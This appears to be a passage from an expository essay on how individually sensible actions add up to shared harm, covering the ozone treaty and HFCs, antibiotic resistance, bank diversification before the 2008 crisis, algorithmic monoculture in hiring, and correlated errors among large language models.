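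The treaty survived because its drafters had planned for revision. Article 6 requires expert assessments at least every four years, and the World Meteorological Organization's *Ozone Assessment Panel Meeting* (2026) describes how the scientific panel still brings new problems to the member governments. A two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on a listed chemical for everyone, without each country ratifying the change. In 1990, governments moved the end date for CFCs in richer countries to 2000, and in 1992 they moved it to 1996. Separate panels of engineers, many of them from companies that used CFCs, reported on what could replace them. Electronics firms found that they could clean circuit boards with water or, in some cases, skip cleaning.

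### Slow recovery

Countries have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty. The chlorine already in the air takes much longer to clear. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that levels of ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen about a third of the way from their peak around 2000 to where they were before the ozone hole. It also cites the 2022 assessment by WMO and the UN Environment Programme, which projected that, if policies stay in place, ozone will return to 1980 levels in about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

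Newer dates may replace these. The executive summary of the next assessment is out, and the full report is expected at the end of 2026, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's page *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). In November, The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reported that researchers expected the hole to recover by the 2070s. An exemption in the treaty could delay recovery. It lets companies keep using ozone-depleting chemicals as feedstock, or raw material for other products, on the assumption that very little escapes. According to research covered in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), rising feedstock emissions and space debris could together set recovery back by up to a decade.

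The size of the ozone hole in a single year is poor evidence of whether the ozone layer is recovering. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, with a maximum of 10.5 million square miles. The Ozone Secretariat attributes its size mainly to an unusually strong polar vortex. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, told reporters that it could have been one to two million square miles larger if levels of ozone-depleting chemicals had been the same as in 2000.

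### Substitutes that warm the climate

Companies replaced CFCs partly with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do not deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, so phasing them out still helped the climate a great deal. But by 2016, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), HFC consumption was rising by 10% to 15% a year because HFCs were replacing older gases and more people were buying air conditioners. Without new controls, HFC emissions would have almost tripled between 2020 and 2050, to the equivalent of 4.26 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

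Unlike the damage from CFCs, this side effect surprised no expert. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change listed HFCs among the gases to limit in 1997, while the ozone treaty was giving companies a reason to make more of them. Governments closed the gap in October 2016 with the Kigali Amendment, which sets these limits:

| Countries | Controls begin | Final cut from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Richer countries | 2019 | 85% by 2036 |
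| Most developing countries | 2024 | 80% by 2045 |
| India, the Gulf states and a few others | 2028 | 85% by 2047 |

By October 2026, 175 of the treaty's 198 parties had ratified the amendment. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, though one year's fall is weak evidence of a trend. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) reports that the 2022 assessment estimated the amendment could avoid 0.3°C to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

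### Can other treaties copy it?

The Protocol dealt with an easier problem than its reputation suggests. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites American government estimates that the United States would gain about $1,373 billion from cutting CFCs even if no other country did, mostly through fewer cancers, at a cost of about $21 billion. A country that stands to gain so much more than it spends has reason to act first and then press others to join, and it can afford to help pay their costs. In the lake example, by contrast, each firm loses by stopping alone. Few people would claim that a country would gain as clearly from giving up fossil fuels on its own.

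The role of substitutes is easy to overstate. When governments signed the treaty in 1987, nobody was selling a good replacement for CFC-12 in refrigerators. Chemists had promising candidates, and the treaty gave companies a reason to finish developing them. The lack of a substitute on the market is therefore a weak argument against a rule, much weaker than the lack of any candidate. The treaty's phase-out of methyl bromide, another ozone-depleting gas, is a test of this. Farmers used it to kill pests in soil, and for some crops they had no equally good replacement. Richer countries were due to stop using it by 2005, but that year the United States still obtained exemptions for more than a third of its 1991 use, and strawberry growers in California kept theirs until 2016. The phase-out succeeded, but it took over a decade longer than planned, and many growers lobbied for delay. HFCs are also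 hard to replace in some uses, including propellants for medical inhalers and fire suppression in aircraft.

When producers are many or hidden, governments depend on measurements of the pollution itself. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although reported production had ended. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, where investigators had found small factories using the gas to make foam. Emissions fell again after the authorities acted. The researchers could trace the emissions because monitoring stations in Korea and Japan happened to be downwind, but large parts of the world have no such coverage.

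HFC-23 is a harder case because factories release it mainly as a by-product of making something else. Its concentration in the air implies higher emissions than countries report. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, governments asked for more analysis and encouraged each other to share data voluntarily, but the Ozone Secretariat says they could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations. They also set the Multilateral Fund at $695 million for 2027 to 2029, down from $965 million for the previous three years. Nearly half of the new total is unspent money from earlier years. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) cites an estimate by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that developing countries would need at least $1.23 billion.

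## Antibiotic resistance

Bacteria are resistant to an antibiotic when they survive doses that would normally kill them or stop their growth. Resistance now causes more than a million deaths a year. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned of this danger at the end of his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin* (1945), in the same year that American pharmacies began to sell the drug. By contrast, nobody could have warned Midgley in 1930 that his refrigerant would thin the ozone layer.

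### What Fleming warned of

Fleming said that microbes were easy to make resistant in the laboratory by exposing them to doses of penicillin too small to kill them, and that this had occasionally happened in patients too. He worried about a time when anyone could buy the drug in a shop. In his example, Mr X buys some for a sore throat and takes too little. The streptococci that survive are resistant, his wife catches them, and she dies of pneumonia because penicillin no longer works. Fleming held Mr X responsible and concluded, "If you use penicillin, use enough."

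Fleming was right that resistance to penicillin would come, but mostly wrong about how. ReAct, an international network that campaigns on resistance, writes that his predictions came true before long, which is a little generous. He warned about ignorant customers who take too little, and did not mention farmers, or doctors who prescribe the drug for people who don't need it. Britain restricted penicillin to prescriptions in 1947, which ended the over-the-counter sales he feared, but resistance spread anyway. At Hammersmith Hospital in London, the bacteriologist Mary Barber found that 14% of the staphylococci from infected patients were resistant in 1946, 38% in 1947 and 59% in 1948. Few of these had become resistant through a weak dose. Most belonged to strains that already made an enzyme that destroys penicillin, and they spread from patient to patient as the drug killed competing bacteria.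 Doctors can still treat a streptococcal sore throat like Mr X's with penicillin.

### How resistance grows and spreads

Suppose an infection contains a billion bacteria, and 100 of them happen to carry a mutation that protects them from a drug. After treatment, all 100 are still alive, along with 1,000 of the others. The resistant share rises from one in ten million to one in eleven, although the drug created no resistant bacteria. The patient's immune system usually kills the survivors. If it doesn't, they multiply or infect somebody else.

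Fleming's advice fits this case, since a stronger dose leaves fewer survivors. It fits less well for the bacteria that live harmlessly in the gut and on the skin. The drug reaches them too, and a longer course gives resistant ones an advantage for longer. Some of these gut and skin bacteria, such as *Escherichia coli* and *Klebsiella*, cause dangerous infections if they get into the urine or blood. Martin Llewelyn and colleagues therefore argued in the *BMJ* in 2017 that doctors should stop telling everyone to complete the course, because shorter treatment works as well for many infections. Officials still give the older advice, as Britain's public health minister did in the UK Health Security Agency's *Over 400 antibiotic-resistant infections each week in 2025* (2026).

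Bacteria can also pass resistance genes to one another, even between species, on small loops of DNA called plasmids. A plasmid often carries resistance genes for several drugs, so using any one of those drugs favours bacteria that resist them all. Travellers, food, sewage and unwashed hands in hospitals spread the bacteria. Without the drug, resistant bacteria often grow more slowly than others, so resistance can recede after people stop using it. However, later mutations can remove the cause of this slower growth.

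### The doctor, the patient and the farmer

A doctor sees a patient with a sore throat, probably from a virus, which no antibiotic can treat. According to a 2013 Cochrane review of medical trials, antibiotics shorten sore throats by about 16 hours on average. They also prevent a few serious complications, but Irene Petersen and colleagues estimated from British records in 2007 that doctors would have to treat more than 4,000 people with sore throats, colds or ear infections to prevent one. The doctor cannot rule out that this patient is the one who would benefit. Writing the prescription takes a few seconds, whereas explaining a refusal takes longer and may annoy the patient.

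Any benefit from an antibiotic goes to the patient who takes it. Most of the harm from resistance falls on other people later, but some falls on the patient. Céire Costelloe and colleagues pooled 24 studies in 2010 and found that people who had taken an antibiotic had about two and a half times the odds of carrying resistant bacteria in the next two months. Few patients hear about this risk, and doctors might do better to mention it than to appeal to the common good.

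Farmers long mixed low doses of antibiotics into feed because it made animals grow slightly faster on the same food. A farmer who stops alone has higher costs than his competitors, like a firm in the lake example that stops discharging waste. Doctors are more like the firms upstream of the village, because if they all prescribed fewer antibiotics, most of the benefit would go to future patients. Prescribing an antibiotic also sometimes saves a life, unlike discharging waste.

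### Counting the deaths

The most thorough estimates come from the Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance project, in *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (2024). It separates deaths attributable to resistance from deaths associated with it. For example, if 30 of 100 patients with a resistant infection die, and only 20 would have died if ordinary drugs had worked, then ten deaths are attributable to resistance. All 30 are associated with it, because those patients would have lived without the infection.

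| Deaths, in millions | 2021 | Forecast for 2050 | Forecast total, 2025–2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributable to resistance | 1.14 | 1.91 | 39.1 |
| Associated with resistance | 4.71 | 8.22 | 169 |

The larger figures include the smaller ones, but news reports sometimes treat them as separate groups, as The Straits Times did in *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026).

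Most of the forecast rise comes from a larger and older population. The death rate attributable to resistance would rise from 14.2 per 100,000 people in 2022 to 20.4 in 2050, but the age-adjusted rate would fall to 12.4. Between 1990 and 2021, these deaths fell by more than half among children under five, largely because vaccines and clean water prevented infections, but rose by more than 80% among people over 70. The forecast number of deaths is about a fifth of the 10 million a year that a British government review projected in 2014, though that review also counted resistant HIV and malaria. All these figures depend heavily on modelling. The project had data from only 23 countries to estimate how many deaths involve sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to infection.

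In 2023 one in six laboratory-confirmed infections was resistant to antibiotics, according to *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* (2025), a World Health Organization (WHO) announcement carried by PAHO, its regional office for the Americas. Resistance had risen since 2018 in over 40% of the combinations of bacterium and drug that WHO monitored, typically by 5% to 15% a year. That is about seven combinations, because WHO's *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report 2025* (2025), which draws on 23 million infections, follows trends for only 16. The one-in-six figure is probably too high for infections in general, since doctors are more likely to send samples from patients who are very ill or whose first treatment failed.

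### Letters and written excuses

English doctors already knew about antibiotic resistance in 2014, when Michael Hallsworth and colleagues tested whether telling them how their prescribing compared with that of others would lead them to prescribe less. From 1,581 general practices with prescribing rates in the top fifth for their area, they randomly chose about half to receive a letter from England's Chief Medical Officer. The letter said that 80% of local practices prescribed fewer antibiotics and suggested some simple steps. Over the next six months, practices that got the letter prescribed 127.0 items per 1,000 patients, against 131.3 in the others. This difference was small, at 3.3%, but it amounted to about 73,000 fewer prescriptions for the cost of postage. Leaflets and posters for patients, which the researchers also sent to some practices, made no measurable difference.

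Daniella Meeker and colleagues tested three methods to reduce unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions over 18 months, with 248 clinicians in 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. They looked only at visits for illnesses that antibiotics do not help, such as flu and acute bronchitis. In some practices, the computer suggested other treatments. In others, clinicians who prescribed an antibiotic had to type a justification for the patient's record, and if they left it blank, the record showed that they had given none. In others, clinicians received a monthly email telling them whether they were among the "top performers", the 10% with the fewest unnecessary prescriptions. Some practices used more than one method.

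| Method | Visits with an antibiotic at the start | At 18 months | Extra fall compared with controls, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (controls) | 24.1% | 13.1% | – |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 (could be chance) |
| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 |
| Comparison with peers | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 |

Prescribing nearly halved even in the control practices, perhaps because those clinicians knew that researchers were watching. A year after the trial ended, unnecessary prescribing had risen from 6.1% to 10.2% in practices that had required a justification, but only from 4.8% to 6.3% in those that had compared clinicians with peers. Requiring a justification may have reduced prescribing mainly because writing one was a nuisance, while some of the clinicians who were compared with peers seem to have changed their idea of normal practice. Neither trial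 measured resistance, and both were probably too small and short to affect it.

### Antibiotics in animal feed

Outbreaks of resistant salmonella in British calves, which also infected people, led the government to appoint a committee under the biologist Michael Swann. Its 1969 report recommended that farmers be allowed to buy antibiotics for feed without a prescription only if the drugs had little or no use in medicine. The government largely followed this advice, but vets could still prescribe the restricted drugs for whole herds.

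Swann's rule also relied on the assumption that a drug was safe to give to pigs if it was not used to treat people. European farmers used avoparcin as a growth promoter. It was not a human medicine, but it is closely related to vancomycin, which hospitals reserve for serious infections. By the 1990s, researchers were finding farm bacteria resistant to both drugs. Denmark banned avoparcin in 1995, and the European Union followed in 1997. Danish farmers had stopped using all growth promoters by the end of 1999, and the EU banned the remaining ones in 2006. Since 2022, the EU has also banned the routine use of antibiotics to prevent disease in healthy herds.

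Frank Aarestrup and colleagues tracked resistance to vancomycin-type drugs in *Enterococcus faecium*, a gut bacterium, on Danish farms. In chickens, the share of resistant bacteria fell from 72.7% in 1995 to 5.8% in 2000. In pigs, it stayed near 20% for two years after the ban. The resistance gene sat next to a gene that protected the bacteria from tylosin, another growth promoter, which farmers were still using. When farmers cut back on tylosin, resistance in pigs fell to 6%.

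Danish farms used about half as much antibiotic in 2001 as in 1994, even though vets had to treat more piglets for diarrhoea. A review for WHO estimated that producing a pig cost around 1% more. The bans clearly worked on farm animals, but how much they protected people is less certain. The United States never allowed avoparcin, yet its hospitals had a worse problem with vancomycin-resistant infections than Europe's, probably because they used so much vancomycin. A 2017 review by Karen Tang and colleagues found that restrictions lowered resistance in animals by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points. It found weaker evidence of a benefit for people, mostly those who worked with the animals.

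### Less use and more resistance

In England, according to the UK Health Security Agency, antibiotic use in the National Health Service fell by 10.7% between 2019 and 2025, but resistant bloodstream infections rose by 16.8%, from 18,086 to 21,129. The EU's record is similar. Giske, Högberg and colleagues (2026), in *Antimicrobial consumption and resistance targets remain largely unmet 5 years before 2030*, describe uneven progress towards five targets. Libnanews' *Antibioresistance* (2026) reports figures for four of them:

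| European Union | Target for 2030, compared with 2019 | Change by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Human antibiotic use | −20% | −5% |
| Bloodstream infections with *Klebsiella* resistant to carbapenems | −5% | +72% |
| With *E. coli* resistant to third-generation cephalosporins | −10% | +16.4% |
| With methicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* (MRSA) | −15% | −19% |

Cutting antibiotic use may still have helped, since resistance could have risen faster without it. In England the yearly increase slowed from 9.3% to 3.2%, though a single year is weak evidence. Resistance also depends on how bacteria spread. Carbapenem-resistant *Klebsiella* moves between patients in hospitals, and a country that prescribes carefully can still import it. In 2018, Peter Collignon and colleagues compared 103 countries and found lower resistance where sanitation, health care and government worked better, but no clear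 link with the amount of antibiotics people took.

English hospitals had some success in limiting the spread of resistant bacteria. In 2004 the government told them to halve bloodstream infections with MRSA, and reported cases fell from about 7,700 in 2003–04 to under 3,000 in 2008–09. Hospitals had improved handwashing and the care of intravenous lines, though the main strains may already have been declining.

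### When people need more antibiotics

A general campaign against antibiotics would kill people, because many still die for lack of them. In a trial in Niger, Malawi and Tanzania, published by Jeremy Keenan and colleagues in 2018, young children received a dose of azithromycin twice a year whether or not they were ill. Their death rate was 13.5% lower than that of children in communities that got a placebo. In a group of treated villages in Niger, 12.3% of the pneumococci, a common cause of pneumonia, were resistant to this type of drug after the treatment, compared with 2.9% in untreated villages. Where many small children die, the benefit of using more antibiotics can therefore outweigh the added resistance, at least for a while.

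*Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* estimates that better care for severe infections and better access to antibiotics could avert 92.0 million deaths between 2025 and 2050, compared with 11.1 million from new drugs against Gram-negative bacteria, the group that includes *E. coli* and *Klebsiella*. The comparison overstates the advantage of better care, because the 92.0 million include deaths unrelated to resistance. Even so, if a target counts only total antibiotic use, leaving a child's pneumonia untreated would count as progress.

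### Why new drugs earn little

A good new antibiotic is worth most to society if doctors keep it for infections that nothing else can treat, but this is bad for the company that makes it. Few patients need the drug at first, they take it for only a week or two, and hospitals compare its price with that of cheap older antibiotics. By the time resistance to older drugs has made it essential, the patent may have expired. The American company Achaogen got approval for plazomicin in 2018, sold less than a million dollars' worth that year, and went bankrupt in April 2019.

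Paying for antibiotics by the packet also gives the seller a reason to encourage their use. In 2022 England began paying two companies a fixed fee of up to £10 million a year each for access to one antibiotic from each company, regardless of how much doctors prescribed. This removes the reason to oversell, but one country's fees cannot cover the cost of developing a drug.

### The missing institutions

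Fleming thought the remedy was to educate people like Mr X, but doctors have known the risks for decades, and their knowledge did not change who benefited from a prescription and who was harmed by it. Where use fell, somebody had the authority to set a rule and the records to see who was following it. Hallsworth's letters were possible only because the health service knew how much each practice prescribed. WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026) reports that only just over half of countries monitor antibiotic use and resistance nationally, and only 36% have a reference laboratory equipped to test the bacteria and fungi on WHO's list. allAfrica's *Patients Running Out of Options As Antibiotics Stop Working Against Common Infections* (2026) explains that doctors in hospitals that take few blood samples often have to choose a drug without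 knowing which will work.

No treaty limits antibiotic use or pays poorer countries to control infections, whereas the Montreal Protocol paid them to give up CFCs. An antibiotics treaty would be harder to write than the Protocol because it would have to cover millions of prescribers and aim for a suitable level of use, which is above zero and differs from place to place. In 2024 governments at the United Nations promised to cut deaths associated with resistance by 10% by 2030, but the declaration is not binding. By 2026, 173 countries had national plans, up from 79 in 2017. Only 22% of countries told WHO that they had both funded their plan and fully carried it out, and the true share may be lower because governments fill in the survey themselves.

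## Safer banks and the financial crisis of 2008

Banks helped cause the financial crisis of 2008 partly by spreading their money over many different assets, a precaution that financial advisers recommend. If every bank does this, they all end up owning much the same assets, and a loss big enough to ruin one may ruin the rest. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US Congress set up to find the causes of the crisis, reported in 2011 that about four million American families had already lost their homes.

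### Two banks and two assets

Suppose one bank owns loans to farmers, another owns loans to shipowners, and the losses on the two sets of loans are independent. Each set has an 80% chance of losing nothing, a 15% chance of losing 10 and a 5% chance of losing 20. A bank fails if it loses more than 9, so each bank has a 20% chance of failing. The chance that both fail is 20% of 20%, or 4%.

Now each bank swaps half of its loans for half of the other's. Each bears half of the combined losses, so both survive if one set of loans loses 10 and the other nothing. They fail only if the combined losses reach 20:

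| Losses on the two assets | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 0.15 × 0.15 | 2.25% |
| 20 and 0, either way round | 2 × 0.05 × 0.80 | 8% |
| 20 and 10, either way round | 2 × 0.05 × 0.15 | 1.5% |
| 20 and 20 | 0.05 × 0.05 | 0.25% |
| Total | | 12% |

The swap cuts each bank's chance of failing from 20% to 12%, so both have a good reason to make it. But the banks now always fail together, so the chance of losing both triples from 4% to 12%.

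The swap also benefits everyone else, since the chance that at least one bank fails drops from 36% to 12%. But with these numbers, it does harm on average if a double failure costs more than four times as much as a single one. That is quite possible, because when only one bank fails, the other can take over its customers and buy its loans. *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises* (Wagner, 2010) showed more generally that diversification makes joint crises more likely, and that full diversification is no longer desirable if such crises carry extra costs.

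*Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (Haldane and May, 2011) extended the idea to any number of banks. Andrew Haldane worked at the Bank of England, and Robert May was an ecologist who had shown that complex food webs can be unstable. In their version, each asset has a small chance of ruining a bank that holds nothing else. With two banks and a chance of 1%, sharing the assets raises the risk of total collapse from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000 but cuts each bank's own risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 5,000. Almost anyone would accept that trade-off, but this simple version leaves out the stronger reasons to worry, which are that different assets can lose value together and that one bank's failure can cause another's.

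### How the losses spread

American house prices had not fallen nationwide since the 1930s, and many banks behaved as if they never would again. Lenders sold their mortgages to investment banks, which pooled thousands of them and sold securities backed by the pool, a practice known as securitisation. Holders of the senior securities were paid first, so they lost nothing until defaults had wiped out the junior ones.

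A pool of two mortgages shows the weakness. Each has a 10% chance of default, and the senior security loses money only if both default. The chance of that is 1% if the defaults are independent, but 10% if the same fall in house prices would cause both. According to the Commission, the rating agency Moody's gave its top grade to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006, and later downgraded 83% of the securities that received that grade that year.

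Banks had come to resemble each other in other ways too. As Haldane and May describe, they relied more and more on short-term borrowing from other financial firms, bought similar packages of loans, and measured their risks with the same "value-at-risk" models. These models estimate a loss that a bank should exceed only rarely, perhaps on one day in a hundred. The estimates usually depend on recent price movements, so they encouraged all the banks to buy in calm years and to sell when prices began to swing.

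Borrowing made the selling much worse. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and capital of 4, so its assets are 25 times its capital. If the assets lose 1, it has assets of 99 and capital of 3, and the ratio rises to 33. To get back to 25 without raising new capital, it has to sell 24 of its assets to repay debt. A loss of 1% therefore forces it to sell about a quarter of what it owns, and if other banks own the same things, its sales reduce the value of their assets too. At the end of 2007, the investment bank Bear Stearns had $11.8 billion of its own capital against $383.6 billion of liabilities, and it was borrowing as much as $70 billion overnight.

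Haldane and May used a simple network of banks to compare the ways trouble spreads. When a bank defaults on its debts, many creditors share the loss, so the shock weakens as it spreads. The shock from forced sales grows, because prices drop further with each bank that fails. Hoarding does not weaken as it spreads either. A bank worried about its own funding stops lending to other banks, and they then do the same. After Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008, lending between banks almost stopped.

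Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets--and make them more stable?* reports the physicist Neil Johnson's objection that nobody should base policy on a toy model before testing it rigorously against data. He compared doing so to flying in a paper plane scaled up to the size of a jumbo jet. He was right that a regulator cannot use the network to work out how much capital a bank should hold. But forced selling by similar firms also happens in real markets. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo studied a few days in August 2007 when many hedge funds that traded shares by computer lost heavily, though the stock market as a whole moved little. They concluded that one large fund had probably sold in a hurry, which hurt other funds with similar holdings and made them sell too. They had to infer this from prices, since the funds kept their trades secret.

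### The people who warned

At a 2003 conference in Jackson Hole, the economists Claudio Borio and William White of the Bank for International Settlements warned central bankers that low inflation could hide a dangerous build-up of debt. Their evidence came from earlier banking crises, which had often followed years when both credit and asset prices rose far above trend. They thought regulators should watch the whole financial system, and central banks should sometimes raise interest rates to restrain a boom even if inflation was low.

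Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, spoke at the same conference in 2005. He argued that fund managers and bankers earned more when they beat their rivals, which tempted them to take risks that rarely showed up in the results. They also had a reason to copy their rivals, because they were less likely to be fired for a mistake that everyone else had made too. He warned that if banks began to doubt each other, lending between them could freeze.

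Both warnings described the mechanism well, but neither gave a date or predicted that American subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit) would set off the crisis. This made them hard to act on. A bank that left the market in 2003 would have missed about four years of profit.

The audience at Jackson Hole also had reasonable grounds for scepticism. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve, believed central banks could not reliably recognise a bubble and should limit the damage after it burst. That approach seemed to have worked when technology shares crashed in 2000. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called the premise of Rajan's paper largely misguided. Relying on the experience of 2000 was the kind of error Merton described.

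Many bankers saw some danger but had reasons to carry on. In July 2007 Charles Prince, the head of Citigroup, told the *Financial Times* that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". He was talking about loans for company takeovers, but the pressure to keep lending was similar in mortgages.

### Was the crisis really unintended?

Hardly anyone wanted the financial system to collapse. It is harder to say how much of the damage came from sensible acts that together caused harm, and how much came from dishonesty, the expectation of bailouts or government policy.

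Fraud was common. The Commission found that banks' reports of suspected mortgage fraud rose twentyfold between 1996 and 2005 and then more than doubled by 2009. But fraud explains the number of bad mortgages better than it explains why the losses did so much damage. The crash in technology shares destroyed more wealth than subprime defaults did, yet few banks failed, largely because banks had not borrowed heavily to own those shares.

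If bankers had known the housing market was about to collapse, they would probably have protected their own money. Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong studied the home purchases and sales of 400 mid-level managers who worked with mortgage securities. On average, these managers did not sell before the crash or become more cautious about buying, and some groups bought more property. This is good evidence that many people in the business believed in the boom, though it does not clear those who misled customers about particular loans.

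Expected bailouts are a more serious challenge to the view that the crisis was unintended, because they could have made banks want to fail together. Viral Acharya and Tanju Yorulmazer argued in 2007 that a government can let one bank go bankrupt but will probably rescue all of them if they fail at once. In the two-bank example, a bank with a single asset has a 16% chance of failing alone, when no rescue may come. After the swap, it never fails alone. So a bank that wants a rescue will make the same swap as a bank that only wants to spread its risks, just as covenants and mild preferences can produce the same segregated city.

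Evidence on the executives is mixed. René Stulz and Rüdiger Fahlenbrach found that bank chief executives generally kept their shares and lost a great deal in the crash, but Lucian Bebchuk and colleagues calculated that the top executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman had already taken out about $2.4 billion in bonuses and share sales since 2000. A rescue also mainly protects a bank's lenders, so lenders who expected one had less reason to ask what the bank was doing with their money.

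Commission member Peter Wallison dissented from its report and blamed government housing policy, especially the targets that pushed the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to support loans to poorer borrowers. The majority thought the two companies had contributed but were not a primary cause. Among mortgages to borrowers with low credit scores, 6.2% of those the two companies had bought or guaranteed were seriously overdue at the end of 2008, compared with 28.3% of those other firms had securitised. Britain, Ireland and Spain, where the American targets did not apply, also had banking crises. American housing policy probably made the country's boom larger, but it cannot explain why banks in so many countries were so fragile.

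### Rules for the whole system

Before the crisis, regulators mostly checked whether each bank was sound, and many looked sound by those tests. Macroprudential regulation instead oversees the financial system as a whole. Haldane and May pointed out that earlier capital rules were meant to give every bank the same small chance of failing, such as 0.1%. They wanted banks whose failure would hurt others most to hold more capital, just as doctors concentrate on the people who infect the most others.

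Regulators have since adopted several tools of this kind:

| Tool | How it works |
|---|---|
| Surcharges on the largest banks | The banks that would do most damage if they failed must hold extra capital |
| Countercyclical buffer | Banks build up capital in good times and may use it in bad times |
| Liquidity rules | Banks must hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals |
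| Limits on mortgages | Households may borrow only so much against the value of a home or their income |
| Central clearing | A single well-protected body stands between the two sides of a trade, so that one default does less harm to others |

The evidence that these tools work is encouraging but limited. Eugenio Cerutti, Stijn Claessens and Luc Laeven compared 119 countries between 2000 and 2013 and found that credit, especially to households, grew more slowly where governments used the tools more. The effect was weaker in busts and in financially open countries, where borrowers could get loans abroad. Because governments often act when they are already worried about a boom, such comparisons cannot easily separate cause from effect.

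Spain offers better evidence because, from 2000, it required banks to set aside money in good years. Gabriel Jiménez and colleagues found that, during the crisis, firms whose banks had larger buffers got more credit and kept more of their workers. But the rule did not stop Spain's property boom, and Spain still needed European help for its banks in 2012.

None of these tools directly requires banks to differ from each other, a goal Haldane and May thought regulators had neglected. Shared rules can even make banks more alike, since every bank has a reason to buy whatever the rules treat as safe. Similar positions have also built up outside banks. In September 2022, British pension funds that had borrowed to buy government bonds all had to sell as prices fell. They had bought the bonds to match their assets to the pensions they owed, so like the two banks, they had been trying to reduce their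 own risk. The Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of bonds to stop the fall in prices.

Regulators then made these funds hold more cash in reserve, and they came through the market turmoil of early 2026 well, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026). The Committee still worries about a few hedge funds with similar strategies. After war broke out between Israel, the United States and Iran, hedge funds cut their net borrowing against British government bonds by £19 billion, or 21%, partly because some of them were abandoning the same positions, but this time the market coped.

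### Many firms, one algorithm

Banks became alike partly by buying similar assets. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses a model of hiring to show that companies can also become alike by taking advice from the same computer system. In the model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each can rely on its own recruiter or on a shared algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate than either recruiter's. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list.

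If both firms use the algorithm, whichever chooses second gets the algorithm's second choice, and any mistake in the ranking affects both. If they use recruiters instead, the second firm gets a fresh opinion, which may spot a good candidate the first recruiter missed. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two fairly natural conditions, there is some level of accuracy for the algorithm at which each firm does better by using it whatever the other does, although both would hire better people if neither used it.

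In a small example of this result, three candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies the likelihood of a ranking by 0.5 for a recruiter and by 0.46 for the algorithm. The recruiters then rank the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%.

| | Average value of the person hired |
|---|---|
| Both firms use recruiters | 2.241 each |
| One firm switches to the algorithm | 2.277 for that firm, 2.229 for the other |
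| Both firms use the algorithm | 2.236 each |

This is the same dilemma that the firms around the lake face, but here the loss is only about a quarter of one per cent. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg (not the Jon Kleinberg of the earlier paper), Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved that the best possible set of choices is worth at most twice what firms get when each acts for itself. They call this reassuring, although losing up to half the value would still be serious. The bound holds for any number of firms and sources of advice, provided the advice is more likely than not to put any two candidates in the right order. If the advice can be badly biased, the loss has no limit.

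### Language models that make the same mistakes

Buying from different suppliers should help only if their systems make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, do so. On one set of multiple-choice questions, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another set, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models from different companies.

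Some of this agreement probably arises because some questions have a tempting wrong answer, which people would choose too. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others. But the cause makes little difference to someone who wants a second opinion if both opinions are wrong.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) later found similar problems in a more practical task. When the models it tested got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a user could not have known which one. The weaker models may also have lowered the vote's score.

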